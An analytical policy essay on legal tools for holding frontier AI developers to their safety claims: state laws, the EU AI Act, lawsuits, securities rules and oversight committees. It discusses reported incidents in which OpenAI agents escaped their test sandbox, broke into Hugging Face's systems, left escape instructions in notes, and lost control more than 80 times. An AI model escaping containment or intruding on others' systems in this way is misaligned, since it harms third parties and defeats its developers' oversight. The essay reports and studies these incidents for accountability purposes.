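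All nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their systems for reporting concerns work. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many employees report concerns, how often the company acts on them, or how many of those employees still work there a year later.

### Wrong, partisan or careless

Employees can misunderstand what they see. For example, an engineer who watches a model escape from a test may not know that another team designed the test to allow it. The laws protect employees who report a reasonable belief, even if it turns out to be mistaken. A mistaken report to an official wastes some of an investigator's time, but a public one can frighten millions of people and damage an innocent colleague's reputation. That is a good reason to encourage employees to go to officials first, but not to punish honest mistakes.

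People who report hidden risks may also have something to gain. Sutskever runs a competitor to OpenAI, and Coxon, who left Anthropic before his shares there vested, still has equity in OpenAI. Someone who expects to lose their job might file a report to make dismissal harder, and SB 53's demanding standard of proof could lead a company to keep an underperforming employee rather than face a possible lawsuit. A company can reduce that risk by documenting poor performance as it occurs. Motive matters most when the evidence is the employee's word, but an internal test result is worth checking whoever provides it.

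The concern that employees will be careless with secrets is harder to answer, because a leak can help competitors or attackers even when the employee is right. Confidential channels to government let employees report a risk without publishing the details. California exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law, and the Attorney General must strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing the reports to other officials. From 2027, the Attorney General must also publish an annual summary of the reports without identifying anyone. The public might then learn that several employees had reported a serious danger without learning how to exploit it.

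Such a channel works only if officials understand the report, have the power to act and do so in time. An employee who had reported the alert of 27 June to a European authority might have had to wait three months before going public. By then, eleven weeks would have passed since the agents first entered Hugging Face's systems. The directive's exception for imminent danger would allow her to speak sooner, but she would risk her career if a court later disagreed that the danger had been imminent.

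## What regulators can demand and check

A regulator can order a company to hand over a document and penalise it for refusing or lying, whereas an evaluator or reporter can only ask. Several laws already apply to frontier developers, some of them written long before AI existed. OpenAI also has duties under agreements it made with California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025.

| Tool | What triggers it | What it yields | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
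|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, report with each model, incident reports | Emergency services office reviews incidents; Attorney General can investigate | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar, with incident reports due in 72 hours | New office in the state's financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
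| EU AI Act | Offering a powerful general-purpose model in the EU | Documents on request and access to the model | The EU's AI Office and experts it appoints | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Consumer-protection law | Misleading or unfair business conduct | Whatever a subpoena or lawsuit can extract | State attorneys general, then a court | Varies by state | In force |
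| Securities law | Selling shares | Prospectus, then regular reports | Directors and banks; officials review but do not vouch for it | Investors' losses, or prison for wilful lies | In force |
| OpenAI's restructuring agreements | Apply only to OpenAI | Meetings with officials and a yearly public report | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Whatever a court orders | In force since October 2025 |

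Only the EU's rules specifically give officials a right to test a model themselves.

### What SB 53 leaves out

California's SB 53 mostly relies on companies to report on themselves. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish, in a system card or elsewhere, a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, usually every three months. Officials may therefore learn about an unreleased model before the public does. But the company writes this summary, which is exempt from public records requests, and no official has to check it against the company's evidence.

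Under the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, a company has a defence only if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that sincerely believed its safeguards were working, but had no good reason to, could still be liable. The Attorney General would not have to prove what executives knew, which is usually the hardest part of showing concealment.

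Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, listed bioweapon filters that were not running on its contractors' traffic. If the Attorney General considered that statement misleading, the company's defense would have to show both that nobody had noticed the gap and that a reasonable company might have missed it for that long.

SB 53 also lets a company redact passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but the company must describe what it cut and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could read the missing passages years after publication.

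The penalties are small relative to Anthropic's revenue. The company took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), so its revenue matches the maximum fine for one violation about every eight minutes. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents, but the section on fines covers only developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

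The largest gap is in the definition of an incident, which requires actual harm in every case but one. A developer must tell the emergency services office within 15 days if someone dies or is injured because a model escaped control or an outsider got at its weights, or if a catastrophe happens. The exception is when a model uses "deceptive techniques" to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If the developer discovers an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority.

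The break-in at Hugging Face did not kill or injure anyone. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, an official at the emergency services office, told a state hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes further and says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That is a broad reading of the exclusion, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company. Snow's conclusion is still reasonable under the law's wording, because breaking through a control is not necessarily deception. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED he still considers it strong but does not think the work is finished.

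### New York and the European Union

New York's law will do little to close this gap. In October 2025, before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the policy tracker MultiState (2025) suggested that she might request amendments to bring it closer to SB 53, and she later did. The legislature's original version would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. The amended version dropped that ban and took much of its wording from California's law, including most of the definition of an incident.

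New York improved on California in two ways. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and the state will have a permanent office to oversee them and publish annual reports. Staff who read every developer's filings should get better at noticing when a filing leaves something out.

The EU has much stronger powers. Its AI Office can demand documents from any developer of a general-purpose model on the EU market. It can also test the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents do not settle whether the developer is complying or if it is investigating a risk that could affect the EU as a whole. It can ask for access to the source code. The European Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

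A developer can also face a fine for giving the AI Office misleading answers or refusing access. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic's maximum fine would be about $2 billion, roughly 2,000 times California's fine for one violation.

These powers are only four months old, and they are weakest before a model goes on the market, when outsiders know least about it. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development up to that point. The Code of Practice partly fills this gap, because its signatories agree to assess risks throughout development and send the AI Office a detailed report on each of the riskiest models. But signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. The AI Office must also protect the confidentiality of what it receives, so a developer could disclose everything to it without anyone else learning anything.

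### Suing over misleading claims

Attorneys general do not need an AI law to act on a misleading safety claim. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing the company of marketing ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks (Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). The suit has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and, against OpenAI alone, fraudulent misrepresentation (ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). It cites a teenager's suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. The case concerns harm to users of a released product, but its legal theory, that a company promised safety while knowing about a danger, could also apply to claims in a system card.

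After the Hugging Face break-in, the Iowa Attorney General and 14 others, all Republicans, wrote to Altman on 3 August that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers and preserve 11 categories of records, including every earlier intrusion by an OpenAI model, the notes in which an agent had left escape instructions, and any employee's request for better safeguards. Such a letter does not compel a company to reveal anything, but a court can punish a company that destroys evidence after receiving one.

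The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that it did so safely. The request is understandable, since such a test caused the break-in, but stopping could have left everyone less informed, because companies discover dangerous abilities by testing for them. Four days after the request, OpenAI announced, based on internal evaluations, that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities.

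Alabama, one of the 15 states, then opened its own investigation. OpenAI replied that it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would give the authorities a technical report, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

California has gone furthest. Its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*). He sued the company on 16 November (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

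The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while ignoring or missing signs that neither was true. No court has ruled on these allegations. The state could win on the nuisance claim without proving that OpenAI's statements were misleading, because that claim concerns the danger OpenAI allegedly created.

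According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office, as part of the investigation, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In September it had publicly described six cases of misbehaviour. The admission shows that a demand from an official can produce a total that a company has not volunteered. It does not prove that OpenAI hid more than 70 serious incidents, because the two figures may use different definitions.

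Companies can resist subpoenas. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is accurate, the subpoenas yielded little beyond the total. A lawsuit is slower but stronger, because each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, as Musk's lawyers did.

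Consumer-protection fines can also be much larger than SB 53's. California's unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but each misleading communication may count as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. Florida's limit is higher, at $10,000 per wilful violation, according to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*.

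In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Californian law, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Their argument is nearly the opposite of the state's. They say the companies "have been frank" about the danger, and use the executives' own warnings as evidence that the companies should stop. Bonta's suit gives companies a reason not to exaggerate their safeguards, but the nonprofits' suit could lead the companies' lawyers to conclude that admitting any danger is risky.

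### A safety claim made to investors

Anthropic's plan to sell shares turned some of its safety claims into statements to investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can recover their losses if the final registration statement contained an important false statement or was misleading because it left out a fact. They do not have to prove that the company knew about the problem. Directors and the banks selling the shares are also liable unless they investigated properly, so people outside the company's safety team have a reason to question what the company writes.

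Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission review a filing and can ask for changes, but they do not certify it. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and it is a crime to claim that one has.

In the first version of its S-1, in October, Anthropic told investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) still thought the company was downplaying the danger "quite a lot", writing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing mentioned extinction only briefly and treated most problems with controlling AI as ordinary ones. Rijo reported that Anthropic added new text on AI safety on 2 November.

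In the second amendment, on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on expectation rather than observation. In their complaint, the nonprofits cite the same amendment's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

Investors would find it hard to prove a forecast false. But the usual legal protection for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that even an opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company omits facts about how it formed that opinion. If Anthropic's records showed that its current models had already met the threshold, its statement about not relying on observation could be misleading. METR's calculation of a 1.97-fold acceleration is a reason to ask whether the models had met it, but does not settle the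 question.

Securities law protects investors, so it is a poor substitute for a safety law. Shareholders can recover only their own losses, even if a disaster hurts millions of other people. A listed company must not tell half-truths, but it has no general duty to disclose every important fact as soon as it learns it. OpenAI has delayed its own public offering, so it does not yet have to publish a prospectus.

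### The agreements behind OpenAI's restructuring

California and Delaware had unusual leverage over OpenAI in 2025 because the company needed them not to object to its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The two attorneys general obtained 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain has tracked. The most important bars the company's directors from considering shareholders' profits in decisions about safety and security. They may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that AI as capable as humans benefits everyone.

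The nonprofit that controls OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require safeguards and halt a release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk trial in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said the committee had also caused delays many other times by asking for more information, and that OpenAI had not resisted.

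Kolter's testimony is sworn evidence that the committee does more than approve what it receives, but it does not show when or why the committee asked for the delays. The company's lack of resistance could mean that it respects the committee or that the requests were easy to meet. The public learned of the requests only because Musk had sued.

The committee's independence is also doubtful. In September, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, although OpenAI had promised to appoint at least one more separate director by late October. The committee consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had its own staff. The group judged that OpenAI might not be complying with three concessions: to consider only the mission, to give the nonprofit enough resources, and to have a majority of independent directors.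 Tyler Whitmer, one of the group's authors, is also a lawyer for the nonprofits suing the five companies, so this is an opponent's assessment.

The attorneys general could find out more than any outside group. OpenAI's leaders must meet regularly with their offices, and one clause lets the Attorney General hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. That solves a common problem for regulators, who often have the right to ask questions but nobody able to judge the answers. But the meetings are private, and no other AI company has made a similar deal with the attorneys general.

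### The Hugging Face break-in under each law

| Tool | Did it cover the break-in? | What came of it, or could |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: incident reports | No, according to the state | OpenAI had no duty to report |
| SB 53: framework and false statements | Possibly, if OpenAI broke its legal framework or misdescribed its safeguards | No public case under these provisions |
| RAISE Act | Not yet in force | Would probably miss a similar break-in in 2027 |
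| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | A confidential report, due within five days of OpenAI learning that its models were involved |
| Consumer-protection law | Yes, according to California | A subpoena, the figure of more than 80 losses of control, and a lawsuit four months later |
| Securities law | Hardly, because OpenAI is not listed | Would matter in a future prospectus |
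| Restructuring agreements | Yes | The attorneys general can ask what the committee knew; no answer is public |
| Hacking law | Unclear | Hugging Face told law enforcement, but prosecutors normally have to prove intent |

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign government had attacked Hugging Face as OpenAI's agents did, it would probably have committed a crime and eventually faced an indictment or sanctions. OpenAI's case is legally difficult because nobody told its agents to carry out the attack.

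OpenAI therefore disclosed more about its losses of control under general consumer law than under California's frontier AI statute. This happened because the break-in had become a scandal, and Hugging Face had made it public first. Bonta would have had no reason to send a subpoena over an incident that no victim noticed.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents and strengthen security throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* points out that OpenAI opposed Wiener's first bill and supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks 18 days before OpenAI did.

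The request would close a gap, and Nathan Calvin of Encode, a frequent critic of OpenAI, welcomed it. But OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition covers the attack on Hugging Face but not the incident on the German wiki, which anyone could edit and which held nothing confidential. OpenAI's amendment would therefore not have covered the incident over which OpenAI faces the stronger accusation of concealment.

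*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells systems for controlling AI, as warning that the proposal could create a "moat" around established developers. He said smaller competitors would struggle to pay for the staff and monitoring it would require. OpenAI made the same argument in 2025, when it wanted fewer state rules, writing that "early-stage teams often cannot" absorb such costs.

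How much the amendment would hurt competitors depends on which companies it covers. If legislators kept the $500 million threshold, most start-ups would be exempt and the burden would fall on companies such as Anthropic, Google and Meta. A new company training its first frontier model might still have to plan for the cost. Kimura accepts that the rules could both protect OpenAI's lead and be necessary. That seems the fairest view, since a start-up's model can break into a hospital's computers as easily as OpenAI's can.

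### Stronger powers

Governments already employ people who could check safety claims. The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test frontier models under agreements with the companies. Because access depends on those agreements, Google was able to release Gemini 2.5 to the public before giving it to the British institute.

A legal right of access would let officials choose which model to test and when. They could test an unreleased version with its safeguards removed, and a company with something to hide could not simply refuse. Government testers can also see classified weapons information that METR cannot, so they can better judge whether a model's answers would help someone build a weapon.

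Regulators would need far more people. In 2025 the British institute put its funding at £66 million a year, about half a day of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Companies can outbid it for almost anyone it wants to hire. It has recruited senior researchers who once worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it could not do the job without such people. But officials who hope to return to those companies may hesitate to embarrass them.

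Each extra copy of an unreleased model could be stolen, so officials should probably test it on the company's own computers. A government might also keep a finding secret because it wanted to use the model's abilities. Soghoian raised a similar possibility when he wondered whether the NSA had already known about the cryptographic weaknesses.

Legislators could instead turn Anthropic's arrangement with METR into a legal requirement for every large developer. Companies could not remove the evaluators or choose friendlier ones. US bank examiners already work this way. Access is useful only if someone acts on what the examiners find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had identified the bank's weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them. Evaluators inside AI companies would need the right to publish a finding or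 report it to an official who could stop the work.

Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission before training or releasing a model above some level of capability. This would shift the burden of proof to the developer, since a missing or unconvincing test would delay the company instead of leaving the public unsure whether the model is safe. Licensing would also have the most serious drawbacks. A slow regulator would hold back useful models, a small developer might never get a licence, and developers elsewhere could carry on without one.

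A licence can also give false comfort. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's first bill in 2024, he warned that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". Aviation has strict licensing, and the US regulator had the legal powers it needed, but it relied on Boeing to explain the design of the 737 MAX. Boeing employees misled it about the aircraft's flight-control software. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, and in 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the government.

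In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed combining these powers. He wants a federal law that requires risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and that lets the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

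The waiting period would give evaluators time to examine a model before it had helped build its replacement. But the period may be too short. METR took sixteen weeks to publish its verdict on Anthropic's July models, even with the company's cooperation. Evaluators would have to start during training or work much faster, which might mean checking less.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic does have an advantage, as it already hosts METR's staff and can afford the rest. Mowshowitz took the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would accept such evaluators by itself but would slow down only if the whole industry did. But Amodei's proposals would give officials the power to stop Anthropic's own training, which a company seeking only protection from competitors would have little reason to request. The risk of capture is greater in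 details such as who defines a "much stronger" model. If legislators left that to the developers, a company could avoid the wait as Google avoided new evaluations for Deep Think.

California could improve SB 53 a good deal without creating a licensing agency. It could require developers to report any loss of control that affects someone else's systems or websites, even if no one is hurt, and it could let a state examiner read the unredacted documents that companies already have to keep. Neither change would make companies' secrets public, and the second would need only a small team of qualified people. Congress could still pre-empt both.
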